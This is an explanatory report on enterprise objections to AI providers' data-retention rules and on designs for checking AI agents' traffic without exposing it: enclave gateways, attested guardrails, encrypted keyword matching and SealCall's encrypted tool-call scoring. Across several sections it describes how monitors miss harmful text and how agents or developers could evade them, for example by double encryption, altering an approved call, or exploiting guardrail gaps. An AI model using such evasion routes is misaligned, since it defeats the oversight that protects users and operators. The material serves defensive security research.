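Microsoft was the first large customer to object. On 10 June, Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new terms. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* describes the worry that if Anthropic's safety systems flagged a conversation, an investigation could expose Microsoft's customer data or corporate secrets to a rival. Limiting access to a few Anthropic reviewers doesn't help much when the customer is worried about Anthropic itself.

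Other organisations made the same calculation. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private puzzles, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. In September, Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) described three more cases: Nvidia was restricting Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks, Booz Allen Hamilton had barred its staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work, and Palantir wanted a guarantee of zero data retention that Anthropic could never revoke. The accounts of these three companies come from unnamed sources, and none of the companies had replied to Reuters.

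Some individual developers objected to the wording of Anthropic's promise to delete data after 30 days "in almost all cases". A commenter in lebovic's Hacker News thread, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, read "almost" as permission to keep data for as long as the company liked. The commenter added that for a coding agent, "all traffic" means practically the entire codebase.

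The rule also had defenders. The newsletter post *Fable 5, why retention is the new normal* called Anthropic honest about the trade-off and predicted that every provider of frontier models would eventually do the same. Anthropic's August risk report, which Axios quotes, described the rule as probably unpopular and a real risk to the business if competitors did not follow. OpenAI instead kept zero data retention for its most capable models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without giving OpenAI the text.

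### What Anthropic changed

In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest US banks. 30-day retention remains the default and the alternative is open only to eligible organisations, though CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called the announcement a reversal. Pogorelec reports that the safeguards reached public beta in November.

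Under the new arrangement, the customer can store the conversations in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access policies and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems still scan a rolling window of that text for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own Claude service, the cloud provider runs these checks instead. When a system finds such signs, it creates a report without prompts or responses for the customer's security team. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't review the conversations, and nobody uses them to train models or classifiers.

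The customers objected to who would read their data, not to monitoring itself. Many banks already watch their own staff for insider threats. Rules on privileged legal documents, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports limit who may see such material, and the customers' own reviewers already have the training and clearance. Letting an outside company hold the data would also have required the customers to notify their clients and rewrite contracts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

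This is a large concession, because Anthropic had argued in June that it needed to hold the text. By September it accepted that, for these customers, its software could inspect text that they held. Human review continues, but the customer's analysts do it, with the full conversation in their own storage. Anthropic gives up the chance to train its detectors on what these customers' attackers do.

The arrangement suits a bank that wants to know if a thief has its credentials or an agent has broken into one of its databases. But if the customer is dishonest, the warning would go to the attacker. Anthropic deals with this risk partly by choosing which customers are eligible. It also offers these customers zero data retention on the Fable models until they move to the new system. During that period, its real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to all traffic. Anthropic can modify or withdraw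 this temporary offer, which is presumably why Palantir asked for an irrevocable one.

### Safeguards that a customer has to take on trust

An operator that reads plaintext can reduce the risk of harm by restricting access to a few reviewers, deleting text early and redacting it before it reaches a log. Contracts can require the operator to report breaches and let the customer sue if it breaks the terms, and outside auditors can check whether staff follow the rules. Recording every access also helps, because an employee who knows about the record is less likely to look up a friend's employer.

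But customers mostly can't see whether any of this happens. Anthropic offers eligible organisations audit logs of access to their data, but these list only accesses made through the controlled route. If an administrator copied the text from a server's memory, the copying would not appear in them. Auditors visit only occasionally and examine only samples. As the tests with planted secrets showed, a provider can also break a retention promise for months before anyone outside notices.

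*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* raises a related objection to both companies' newer designs. The companies promise that employees can't see the data, but their software still reads it. When the two plans appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the exact criteria for calling something unsafe. Customers therefore had to trust both the software and each company's judgement about what it should look for.

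A court can also overrule a retention policy. In the New York Times' copyright suit, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it never had their data. Early deletion protected those customers better than any access rule could have.

### Whether hardware only moves the trust

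Defenders of access rules can reply that the technical alternatives also require trust. The Model Vault service from Cohere, a Canadian AI company, is a good test of that claim. In September, Cohere began offering the service inside enclaves that cover both the main processor and the Nvidia chips that run the model. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) quotes a Cohere director who says that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see customer data, and that every response comes with an attestation report.

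A customer who relies on that report trusts the chip makers to have built the isolation correctly, and may also be trusting Intel's verification service, which confirms at start-up that the machine matches an approved configuration. At launch, Cohere had only announced plans to publish the code that serves the model. Outsiders couldn't yet check that the code doesn't log or leak prompts, so customers had to rely on Cohere's promise, much as they would with zero data retention.

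The reply therefore answers the claim that an enclave removes the need for trust, especially when the enclave runs unpublished code. It is weaker once outsiders can inspect the code and match it to the measurement. Intel has no ordinary reason to want the sales firm's internal prices and doesn't receive them in the course of business. A gateway operator does receive them, and its rules have to hold for every administrator every working day. If an enclave's operator changes the program to copy prompts, the customer's software can detect the change and refuse to connect, whereas a gateway operator can start copying prompts without changing anything the customer can check.

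Access rules are most convincing when the company whose secrets are at stake also runs the gateway. The sales firm can read its own logs, dismiss an administrator who misuses them and decide how long to keep the quotation. Its employees still have to trust it with what they type. But the firm doesn't have to verify another company's promise about how it will handle the prices until it sends the request to a model provider or hires an outside company to inspect it.

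## The case for running the checks inside a hardware enclave

A company that hires an outside gateway mostly can't see whether the operator's staff follow its access rules. If the gateway runs in an enclave, and the hardware works as intended, the staff can't read the requests. A security check running in the same enclave could read them without giving anyone outside a copy.

### A gateway whose operator cannot read the traffic

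AEGIS, the system that Xie and colleagues propose, splits a gateway in two. The code that handles requests and responses runs in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. Customer accounts, billing and the choice of provider stay on the host, the ordinary machine the operator controls.

Some of the work happens once per release, before any request. The operator publishes the source code, the build instructions and the resulting measurement, signs them, and enters them in a public log that it can't rewrite without being detected. The client, or a coding agent working for it, reads the code, rebuilds it and confirms that the measurement matches. From then on the client accepts only that measurement.

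When the sales employee's agent asks for a quotation, the request goes through these steps:

1. A small program on the employee's computer, called a sidecar, sends the enclave a new random number. The enclave returns an attestation containing its measurement, the random number and a hash of its TLS certificate.
2. The sidecar checks the hardware's signature and compares the measurement with the one it has saved. The random number shows that the attestation is fresh, and the hash ties it to this connection. The sidecar then "pins" the certificate, which means that it accepts no other for the rest of the session.
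3. Only now does the sidecar send the request. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
4. The enclave decrypts the request and asks the host where to send it. The host receives the customer's gateway key and a few labels, such as the model's name, but none of the text. It replies with the name of a provider and a key for that provider's service.
5. The enclave looks up the provider's address in a list inside the measured code and forwards the text unchanged over a new encrypted connection. The host can choose a name from the list but can't supply an address of its own.
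6. The response comes back through the enclave, also unchanged. The host gets the token counts, the status and the response time, which it needs for billing.

Xie and colleagues contrast this order with the order used by gateways whose customers check a signed receipt after the response arrives. A receipt can show that the wrong program handled a request, but only after that program has read the request.

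The researchers tried four attacks on both an ordinary gateway and AEGIS: rewriting a tool call, swapping in a lookalike package, rewriting only when a chosen trigger appeared, and scanning for secrets. All four worked on the ordinary gateway but failed on AEGIS because its host had no plaintext to read or change. They also recorded the host's network traffic during a live response and found only ciphertext. The operator can still drop requests or pick among the listed providers. The tests cover only the attacks the researchers thought of and leave out physical attacks on the hardware.

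The forwarding code is 851 lines long, short enough for a customer to read. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in it and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight, Claude Code found all ten, and neither flagged the clean version. The 851-line count excludes the enclave toolkit and the underlying operating system, which every customer also has to trust.

The enclave adds little delay. For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, and the same forwarding code outside an enclave added 3.7, so the enclave accounts for about 2 milliseconds of a model call that takes around a second. The delay grows with the size of the request, reaching 183 milliseconds for a 4 MB body, because every byte is encrypted and copied across the enclave boundary.

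AEGIS forwards requests but does not inspect them. If the model proposed an email with the internal price list attached, AEGIS would deliver that tool call to the agent unchanged. Xie and colleagues put harmful calls from the model itself outside their scope. The provider still receives the full text. AEGIS is evidence that a gateway can be sealed with little overhead, but the security checks would have to be added.

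### What the four checks would add

An enclave gateway is well placed to run the checks because the agent resends its history at every step, which gives the enclave everything a tool-intent judgement needs. The enclave could also hold back a proposed email until a classifier approved it.

Adding the classifier would make the trusted code larger. Xie and colleagues used a broader way of counting lines and measured AEGIS at 1,236 lines and the nearest open-source enclave gateway at 10,434. The larger gateway converts requests between formats and handles provider selection and payments inside its enclave. Those features aren't security checks, so the comparison shows how fast trusted code grows rather than how much a detector would add. A detector could easily add more than those features do, since it often comes with a Python interpreter, machine-learning libraries and a model. Pattern Labs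 and Anthropic recommend keeping third-party code in an enclave to a minimum, because a bug in any of it could expose the plaintext. That advice matters particularly for a detector because it reads text that attackers wrote.

Adding a detector also makes the audit harder. An auditor of AEGIS has to confirm that text leaves the enclave unchanged and that the host learns nothing beyond details such as sizes, timing and token counts. A detector handles requests differently depending on their text, and the host may notice when one never reaches the provider, so the auditor then has to judge how much that reveals.

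Some checks would also need to keep data between requests. AEGIS keeps nothing from one request to the next, so an operator can't gain anything by restarting the enclave from an old saved state. A tool-intent check could work the same way, because the history arrives with each request. But a check that counted an account's blocked attempts would have to store the count, and an operator who could reset it would defeat the check.

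#### Changing the rules without changing the program

The list of providers in AEGIS is part of the measured code, so adding a provider changes the measurement. If developers also built detection rules into the measured code, each new attack pattern or confidential project name would change the measurement, and customers would have to audit the gateway again. Xie and colleagues also let customers accept any new measurement signed with a key they trust, which is much easier but requires trusting whoever holds the key.

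A different design avoids most of these updates. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) describes an enclave gateway whose measured program only interprets rules, which arrive later as data. These rules cover routing and prices. The operator signs a policy listing the providers it offers, and the client sends its own list with the request. The enclave allows only providers on both lists. A client can also set conditions, such as allowing provider B only after provider A has timed out. The prototype, which ran on Amazon's enclaves, completed 30 live requests, each with a single permitted route.

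Security rules could work in much the same way. The sales firm could add a new price list to its blocked files in the morning without anyone rebuilding the gateway. Both the firm and the operator have to permit an action, so the operator could make the rules stricter but could not approve a destination the firm had excluded. But the firm could no longer use the measurement to determine which rules were in force, so its software would have to check them separately.

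A classifier can be treated as data too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that one well-designed loader can run many different models. The customer would then check the measurement of the loader and a hash of the classifier's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

#### Protected memory for large classifiers

The enclave in the AEGIS tests had two virtual processors and 3 GiB of memory. Llama Guard 3 8B, the classifier that Cloudflare uses, has about 8 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters alone take up about 16 GB, more than the enclave had. A classifier of this size normally runs on a graphics processor (GPU), so the GPU's memory has to be inside the protected boundary as well.

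Nvidia's H100 GPU has a mode for processing data in protected memory. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the enclave on the main processor decrypts the request and encrypts it again for the GPU, which decrypts it in its own protected memory. *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* reports that running standard software this way took 1.87 times as long, because of the encryption between the two chips. After the researchers optimised the transfers, protection added about 1% to the response time for models with more than 30 billion parameters. Most guardrails are much smaller than that and finish sooner, so the transfers would probably take up a larger share of their running time.

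### Masking secrets before the provider sees them

The sensitive-data check is probably the easiest to move into an enclave, because fairly small programs can do much of it. *Portcullis* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a gateway built at ByteDance that runs in an enclave on Intel processors. Like other redacting gateways, it swaps sensitive items for placeholders. But it keeps the originals in the enclave's encrypted memory until it restores them in the response, so even the gateway's operator can't read them.

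Portcullis combines four detectors. One matches fixed patterns, such as the format of an email address. Two are general tools for recognising names and other personal details, and the fourth is trained on the company's own database.

Inside the enclave, masking a prompt took 33.83 milliseconds and restoring the response took 2.79, together 1.33% of the 2,744 milliseconds the model took. Outside an enclave, the same steps took 31.87 and 2.16 milliseconds, so the hardware protection added about 2.6 milliseconds in total. Part of the speed comes from the gateway caching items it has already found, so a prompt full of new names might take longer.

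How much the detectors missed depended heavily on whether they knew what to look for:

| Detector | Missed in a general set of personal data | Missed in Enron's company emails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | 79% | 31% |
| Presidio, a general tool | 27% | 4% |
| BERT-NER, a general language model | 11% | 2% |
| Detector trained on the company's database | 63% | 0.9% |

BERT-NER did best on the general data. Its false positive rate there was about 0.2% in the detailed results, although Zhan and colleagues give 2% in their discussion. The company's own detector did worse than both general tools on unfamiliar data but missed almost nothing in the emails, where the sensitive names and addresses were in its database.

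These results are encouraging for the sales firm, which could list its internal prices so that the enclave masks the €14,200. But masking can also stop the model from completing a task. If the employee asks for a 5% discount, the model can't calculate it from a placeholder. Xie and colleagues decided against masking in AEGIS because rewriting content can break the tool calls an agent depends on.

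An enclave also can't make up for a detector's mistakes. If the detector misses 11% of the personal details, an ordinary provider receives that 11% in plaintext, however well the gateway protects its own memory.

### Judging an agent's actions inside an enclave

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) comes closer to a sealed tool-intent check. It runs an agent and its monitoring program in a protected virtual machine, and the language models on an H100 GPU in protected mode. It is designed to let regulators test an AI system before release without seeing the developer's model weights.

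Before the agent opens any outside material, a separate planning model reads the user's request and writes an ordered list of the tool calls it expects, so an attacker's hidden instructions can't influence the plan. The monitor compares the tool and arguments of each call the agent proposes with the next item on the list, and blocks the call unless they match exactly.

A second check covers privacy law. The monitor summarises each disclosure as a sender, a recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the conditions of the transfer. A judge model with 9 billion parameters checks whether the disclosure complies with HIPAA or the EU's data protection law. For example, a hospital might comply if it sent test results to an insurer for payment, but would not if it sent the same results to a marketing company.

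The comparison with the plan made no mistakes in the tests, as expected of an exact comparison, but the judge made some. Duddu and colleagues tested the judge on a pool of 150 disclosures, half of them lawful, with three models acting as the agent. It blocked all the unlawful disclosures by two of the agents and 82% of those by the third. It wrongly blocked between 4% and 10% of the lawful ones.

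The exact comparison would be hard to use for the quotation, because the planner has to write the email's arguments before anyone has opened the price list and so can't include the price. The monitor would block a good email unless the plan left the text open, and then another check would have to judge the text. Duddu and colleagues accept that their system may block harmless actions. This matters less in a test before release, where regulators mainly want to know how often an agent departs from its plan, than for an employee waiting to send a quotation.

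KNOX handles changing rules by putting the policy for each prompt into a signed record, along with hashes of the models that planned, acted and judged. A regulator can then confirm which rules applied to a particular request, even though the program's measurement stays the same. As part of the policy, KNOX also restricts which operating-system functions the agent may use for each prompt. The attestation doesn't directly prove that these restrictions were switched on, because the hardware measures the system only as it starts, before they are applied. Duddu and colleagues leave this to future work.

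KNOX has a reported overhead of less than 1% of the running time for an agent that already runs in an enclave. That figure covers the comparisons, record-keeping and attestation, but not the time the judge model takes to read and decide, which is likely to account for most of the added time when a check depends on meaning.

The signed record also contains the agent's tool calls, so a regulator checking the quotation could read the email. This suits KNOX's purpose, but a firm that wanted to keep its prices from the inspector would need a record with much less in it.

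### Proving that a guardrail ran

Users of someone else's agent face a different problem, because its developer can advertise a guardrail and then leave it out. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses an enclave to prove that a particular guardrail ran.

The developer puts a published guardrail into a wrapper program and loads it into an enclave, which measures the wrapper. The developer then loads its private agent into the same enclave. The agent isn't part of the measurement, so its design stays secret, but its messages and tool calls all pass through the wrapper. The attestation contains the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the agent's response. A user can check that the expected code produced the response and that nobody has altered the response since. In the researchers' Telegram demonstration,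 the hash covered only the response, so the attestation didn't show which question the agent had answered.

The researchers tried changing a line of the guardrail, a byte of the attestation and the response itself. The user's verification software detected every change.

The enclave added much more time here than in AEGIS or Portcullis. Running the guardrail and generating the response took 25% to 38% longer than without an enclave, which Jin and colleagues attribute to encryption and the network relays inside it. Creating an attestation added about a tenth of a second. The enclave also needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for one that could run the agent without an enclave.

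Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as a proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe texts, and an attestation would have been equally valid for the 46% it missed. A dishonest developer can also study the published guardrail and find harmful wordings it lets through. If the wrapper has a flaw that lets the agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent could bypass the guardrail.

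#### The classifier outside the enclave

The setup is also unsuitable for protecting confidential text, because the enclave sent the text to Llama Guard through OpenRouter instead of running the classifier itself. Both OpenRouter and the company hosting the classifier could have read the text.

This is not a flaw in the study, which aimed to prove that the guardrail had run. Jin and colleagues state that they don't assume the input or output is secret from the agent's developer, who usually handles the conversation anyway. The agent's main model also ran on an outside service. The published code shows every outside service that the enclave calls, and the researchers let the user decide whether to trust those services.

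If the sales firm used the same arrangement to keep its quotation private, the attestation would be valid, but the firm's internal prices would still reach two more companies. The firm would notice only by reading the code or a list of the addresses the enclave can send text to. AEGIS's fixed list of destinations would make the problem easy to spot, because the outside classifier would have to appear on it.

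An outside classifier also weakens the proof. The attestation shows that the enclave requested a Llama Guard verdict from OpenRouter, but it can't show which model produced the verdict. A host could run a cheaper model, or approve everything, without changing the enclave's measurement. Running the classifier on a protected GPU would solve both problems, but it would require extra hardware.

### Attested gateways and fully enclosed services

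Companies already sell gateways that run in enclaves. These gateways differ mostly in what happens to the request after it leaves them.

OpenGradient's *Private Inference* describes a service that reaches models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. A separate relay passes the encrypted request to the service's gateway, so neither the gateway nor the provider sees the user's network address. The provider still receives the request in readable form. Hiding the address helps a person whose question doesn't identify them, but it doesn't hide the identity of a firm that sends a quotation, because the text names both the firm and its customer.

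RedPill offers two levels of protection. Its gateway runs in an enclave and connects to more than 250 models from any provider. For a smaller group of models, hosted by a company called Phala, the model also runs on protected GPUs.

Phala's gateway accepts only providers that can show evidence of an enclave, and it refuses to forward a request if the evidence fails its checks. Phala's *Trust Boundary* explains that for some providers this evidence covers the machine that runs the model, but for others it covers only a router in front of it. The page also explains that ordinary client software doesn't check the gateway's attestation, so a firm that only changed the web address in its agent's settings would be sending requests to an enclave it had never verified. To verify the enclave, the firm has to install Phala's verification software or write its own.

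The choice for a customer is roughly as follows:

| | Enclave gateway with an ordinary provider | Gateway, checks and model all in enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| Who else can read the request | The provider and possibly its cloud host | Nobody, if the hardware and the code are sound |
| Which models the customer can use | Any that the gateway supports | Only those that someone offers in an enclave |
| What an auditor has to review | The gateway and its detectors | These and the software that runs the model |
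| Where the provider's own safety checks run | On the provider's ordinary servers | In an enclave too, or the text has to leave |
| Where protected GPUs are needed | For large classifiers | For large classifiers and the model |

An enclave gateway with built-in checks prevents the gateway's operator, and any outside company that would otherwise have scanned the text, from reading the quotation. This benefits a firm that already accepts its provider's terms, and it lets the firm keep using whichever model is best for the work.

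The provider and any cloud host it rents from can still read the plaintext. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents a design for running models inside enclaves to solve this problem. Only running both the checks and the model inside enclaves keeps the plaintext from these two parties. The customer can't adopt this setup alone, because the model's owner has to agree to run the model that way or release its weights so that others can.

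Full enclosure also changes where the checks can run. If the employee's device encrypted the request directly to the model's enclave, a gateway could forward it but not inspect it. The firm's checks would have to run either next to the model on the provider's machines or in another enclave that the device also trusted. Phala's gateway enclave is closer to the second option. It decrypts the request, so a check could read it there, and then re-encrypts it for the provider it has verified. Two enclaves then hold the plaintext, and the firm has to verify the code in both.

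Neither design covers the agent's tools. Phala warns that tools, browser automation and telemetry can expose data outside the protected part of the system, so the mail service and any outside debugging service the firm uses would still receive plaintext.

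## The case for computing the check on encrypted data

Text inside an enclave is readable, so an enclave protects a request only if its hardware works as designed. Some cryptographic methods instead let a server check a request it can't read. The server needs no special hardware, and an intruder who breaks into it finds only ciphertext. But developers have to build the check from the few operations that work on encrypted data, which limits what it can detect.

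### Matching keywords in encrypted traffic

Long before AI agents existed, *BlindBox* (Sherry, Lan and colleagues, 2015) described a network filter that finds keywords in ordinary web traffic without decrypting it. The sender's computer encrypts the traffic with TLS as usual. It also cuts the text into overlapping pieces of eight characters, encrypts each piece separately, and sends them as a second stream. The phrase "internal price" begins with the pieces "internal", "nternal " and "ternal p". The filter holds keywords encrypted under the same key, which it never receives, and looks for pieces that match.

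If identical pieces of text always produced the same ciphertext, the filter's operator could guess words from how often each ciphertext occurs. The sender therefore mixes a counter into the encryption so that each repetition looks different. The filter keeps a counter for every keyword and uses it to work out which ciphertext to look for next. The operator learns where a keyword occurs but almost nothing about the rest of the text.

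This would suit a simple sensitive-data check. The sales firm could put a marker phrase in its internal price list, and the filter would catch a message if the agent had pasted the whole list into it. It would miss a message containing only the price, unless the firm had also listed the price as a keyword.

Sherry and colleagues measured how many real rules BlindBox could express. Single keywords covered every rule for document watermarks and parental filters, but at most 5% of the rules in four sets used to detect network intrusions. Combinations of keywords at given positions covered 29% to 67% of each set. The remaining rules use more complex patterns or scripts that need the plaintext. For those, BlindBox has a mode in which a single keyword match, even an accidental one, reveals the connection's decryption key, and a second machine can then read the whole conversation.

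Setting up a connection was slow, taking 97 seconds with 3,000 rules. For each keyword, the two ends of the connection send the filter a scrambled program that encrypts the keyword without revealing the key to the filter or the keyword to the two ends. Later work on this step includes PrivDPI and, more recently, *PrivBox* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2025).

BlindBox also requires either the sender or the receiver to be honest. A dishonest sender could encrypt harmless pieces alongside harmful traffic, so the receiver cuts up and encrypts the traffic again and compares the results. *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (2020) objects that malware and the server it contacts may both belong to the attacker, in which case nobody makes that comparison. For requests to a model, the provider would be the receiver and would have to install the BlindBox software.

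### Proving that hidden traffic obeys a rule

*Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022) moves the checking to the sender. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The user's software downloads the network's policy, encrypts its traffic with ordinary TLS and attaches a proof that the hidden text complies. The filter drops anything without a valid proof. The website needs no changes.

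A dishonest user might try to encrypt one text and prove something about another. This is possible in principle because TLS 1.3 does not guarantee that a ciphertext has only one valid decryption. Grubbs and colleagues prevent this by tying each proof to the key that the user and the website agreed on when they opened the connection.

One of their test policies was a list of forbidden web domains. The filter could check a proof in 2 to 5 milliseconds, but the user's computer took about 14 seconds to produce the first proof on a connection and 3 to 8 seconds for each later one. *Zombie*, by Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, cut the delay for domain lookups to less than 300 milliseconds, largely by doing the slow part while the computer was idle. It also added support for the kind of text patterns that sensitive-data checks use, which took 1 to 2 milliseconds per byte. At that rate, a 100-kilobyte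 request from an agent would take 100 to 200 seconds.

Their software handles only public policies that apply to one network packet at a time and keep no state between packets. These limits rule out a check that compares an email with an instruction from twenty messages earlier, though Zhang and colleagues don't consider them fundamental. A user can also encrypt a text a second time before sending it, and the proof would then cover only the outer layer. Grubbs and colleagues deliberately allowed this because they wanted their filter to be no harder to evade than existing ones. An agent under an attacker's control could hide the prices the same way.

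Both methods work for rules about particular strings of text. Neither was built to decide whether an email is what the employee asked for.

### Arithmetic on ciphertext

Homomorphic encryption is more flexible because it lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Suppose a user's device encrypts 3 and 4. The server can add the two ciphertexts to get one that decrypts to 7, or multiply them to get one that decrypts to 12. The server has keys that let it do this arithmetic, but only the device has the secret key for decryption.

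Most work on running AI models on encrypted data uses a scheme called CKKS, named after the initials of its four inventors. CKKS works on decimal numbers and gives slightly inexact results. A single ciphertext can hold thousands of numbers, and one operation acts on all of them at once. The scheme supports addition, multiplication and rotation, which shifts every number along by a chosen number of places.

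CKKS can't directly compare two numbers, pick the larger or take a square root, so programmers have to approximate these steps with long chains of additions and multiplications. Each multiplication in a chain uses up some of the ciphertext's capacity for more multiplications, and when that capacity runs out, the server has to restore it with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. A check therefore takes little compute if it needs few multiplications in a row and no comparisons.

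### How SealCall checks a tool call

Luo and colleagues designed SealCall around such a calculation. It lets an outside auditor score an agent's tool calls without the audit-induced privacy exposure that a readable check would cause. The design divides the work among three domains:

- The agent execution domain runs the agent and supplies each proposed call, together with the task and the history.
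- The user control domain contains a trusted program called the controller. It reads all this text, holds the secret key and decides whether a call may run. It can run on the user's own computer or on a host the user trusts.
- The audit service domain is the auditor's server. It receives ciphertext and returns ciphertext, and it can neither decrypt a request nor release a call.

When the office agent proposes its quotation email, the check proceeds as follows:

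1. The controller saves the email with its final recipients and text. It labels the pending check with a hash of the tool's name, the call's identifier, a one-time random number and the current state of the task.
2. It shortens the context. The employee's instruction and the proposed call stay whole. The controller searches earlier tool results for the values in the call's arguments and keeps up to 96 characters on either side of the matches it selects. In the tests this reduced the text to about a fifth.
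3. It converts what remains into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A small language model running locally turns the text into 384 numbers. Further numbers record which tool the agent wants to use, what types of arguments it has filled in, and whether their values appeared in the instruction, the history, both or neither. A trained formula then condenses everything into 128 or 256 numbers and scales the vector to length 1.
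4. It encrypts the vector with CKKS and sends it to the auditor.
5. The auditor's server holds up to 32 vectors made from calls known to be unsafe, also encrypted under the controller's key. It computes a similarity score between the new vector and each of these references and returns the encrypted scores.
6. The controller decrypts the scores and takes the highest. If it reaches a set threshold, the controller blocks the call.
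7. Otherwise the controller releases the saved email, provided that the verdict belongs to this call and the state of the task hasn't changed. A late, repeated or mismatched verdict leaves the call blocked.

Without the last step, an agent could get approval for a proper email and then add a blind-copy recipient before sending it. The researchers' software passed all 36 tests of this step, including ones with altered calls and reused verdicts.

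The shortening in the second step could cause problems with the quotation. The search appears to look for whole argument values, so it would find the customer's address in an earlier result. But the email body is one long value, so the controller might not trace the €14,200 in it back to the price list.

### Why a small error does not change the verdict

As a simplified example with two-number vectors, suppose the proposed email becomes the query (0.6, 0.8), and the auditor has two unsafe references, (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). The similarity score is the dot product, calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results.

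- For the first reference, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.
- For the second, 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60.

Every vector has length 1, so a score of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The server does these multiplications and additions on ciphertext, and no product is multiplied again, so it never needs bootstrapping. The controller decrypts the scores, 0.96 and 0.60, and blocks the email because the higher one is above the threshold of 0.90. CKKS handles picking the higher score and comparing it with the threshold badly, so SealCall leaves both steps to the controller.

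CKKS might return 0.9600012 instead of 0.96. The first reference has the highest true score, 0.96. If ε is the largest possible error in any score, the first reference's decrypted score is at least 0.96 − ε, and no decrypted score is above 0.96 + ε. The highest decrypted score must lie between these limits, so it could fall below 0.90 only if ε were greater than 0.06. The largest error that Luo and colleagues measured in SealCall's final score was about 0.0000015, which is about 40,000 times smaller than 0.06.

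More generally, if s is the true highest score and τ is the threshold, the encrypted and plaintext verdicts agree whenever s and τ differ by more than ε. An error could still flip the verdict on a call that scored 0.9000005, but that call would be borderline even in plaintext.

### How well SealCall performs

The test data were the 1,252 calls from public agent benchmarks on which Luo and colleagues also tested their tool-name classifier. Of these, 717 were labeled safe and 535 unsafe. The researchers kept related calls together when they split the data, so that no task appeared in both SealCall's training and its testing.

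SealCall reached an F1 score of 0.840 and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the safe calls. An agent that made 20 harmless calls would have about two blocked if the rate carried over to real work. The researchers also tried a threshold that had flagged no more than 10% of safe calls in a calibration set. On the test calls it flagged 15.3%, so a firm couldn't assume that a limit set in advance would hold.

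In a separate check of the encryption, the encrypted calculation led to the same decision as the plaintext one in all 760 records. The records cover 380 queries, each in two data formats, and some used other scoring methods. This is good evidence that encryption doesn't make the detector worse, as expected from the error argument.

One encrypted scoring operation took 0.176 seconds on average on a single thread of an ordinary Intel processor. With local preparation, the total was about 0.66 seconds, and one check in twenty took longer than 1.16 seconds. These figures exclude the time needed to send about a third of a megabyte from the controller over the network for each call. A delay of this size would hardly matter before sending an email, but it would add up for a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls.

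Comparing a call with known unsafe examples was not the best way to score it. The researchers gave the same inputs to other methods that can also run on ciphertext:

| Scoring method | F1 on all 1,252 calls | Safe calls wrongly flagged | Time per encrypted scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity to an unsafe example (SealCall) | 0.840 | 11.2% | 0.176 s |
| Similarity to the average unsafe example | 0.818 | 12.0% | 0.016 s |
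| Logistic regression | 0.913 | 8.9% | 0.043 s |
| Support vector machine | 0.905 | 5.2% | 15.267 s |

The times come from one trained model of each kind. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a learned weight and adds up the results, so it needs only one dot product. It was more accurate than SealCall and about four times faster. SealCall's advantage is that an analyst on the user's side can see which known attack a blocked call resembled, which helps when investigating an alarm. Most firms would probably still prefer fewer mistakes.

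#### Changed permissions

The more worrying result comes from Luo and colleagues' 80 "policy worlds", sets of cases in which only the user's permission changes. Each set has a permitted and a forbidden case, each worded in two ways. SealCall never got all four decisions in a set right, and neither did logistic regression or the other methods. SealCall did worst, with an F1 score of 0.171, when the change concerned the purpose for which the user had allowed an action.

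SealCall did much better when a task's wording changed but its meaning did not, deciding correctly on all three versions of 77.6% of the tasks. The vector seems to represent the kind of call the agent is making better than it represents what the user has allowed. In the quotation example, SealCall might detect that an email containing prices looks risky, but not whether the employee had approved sending those prices to this customer.

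Encryption did not cause this failure, since the same methods make the same mistakes in plaintext. The controller condensed the task into a few hundred numbers before encrypting anything, and the auditor can't recover a distinction that those numbers no longer contain. The policy worlds are artificial and use only two basic sentence patterns in total, so the result may exaggerate how often SealCall would fail in an office. It still weakens the case for using SealCall as a tool-intent check, because such a check has to judge permission.

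### What the outside auditor adds

The controller could do the auditor's calculation itself. After the local preparation, scoring a call in plaintext takes about 19 microseconds, roughly 9,000 times less than scoring it under encryption. The slow part of the preparation, in which the language model reads the text, already happens on the user's side, and the auditor computes only a few dot products, which any phone could do.

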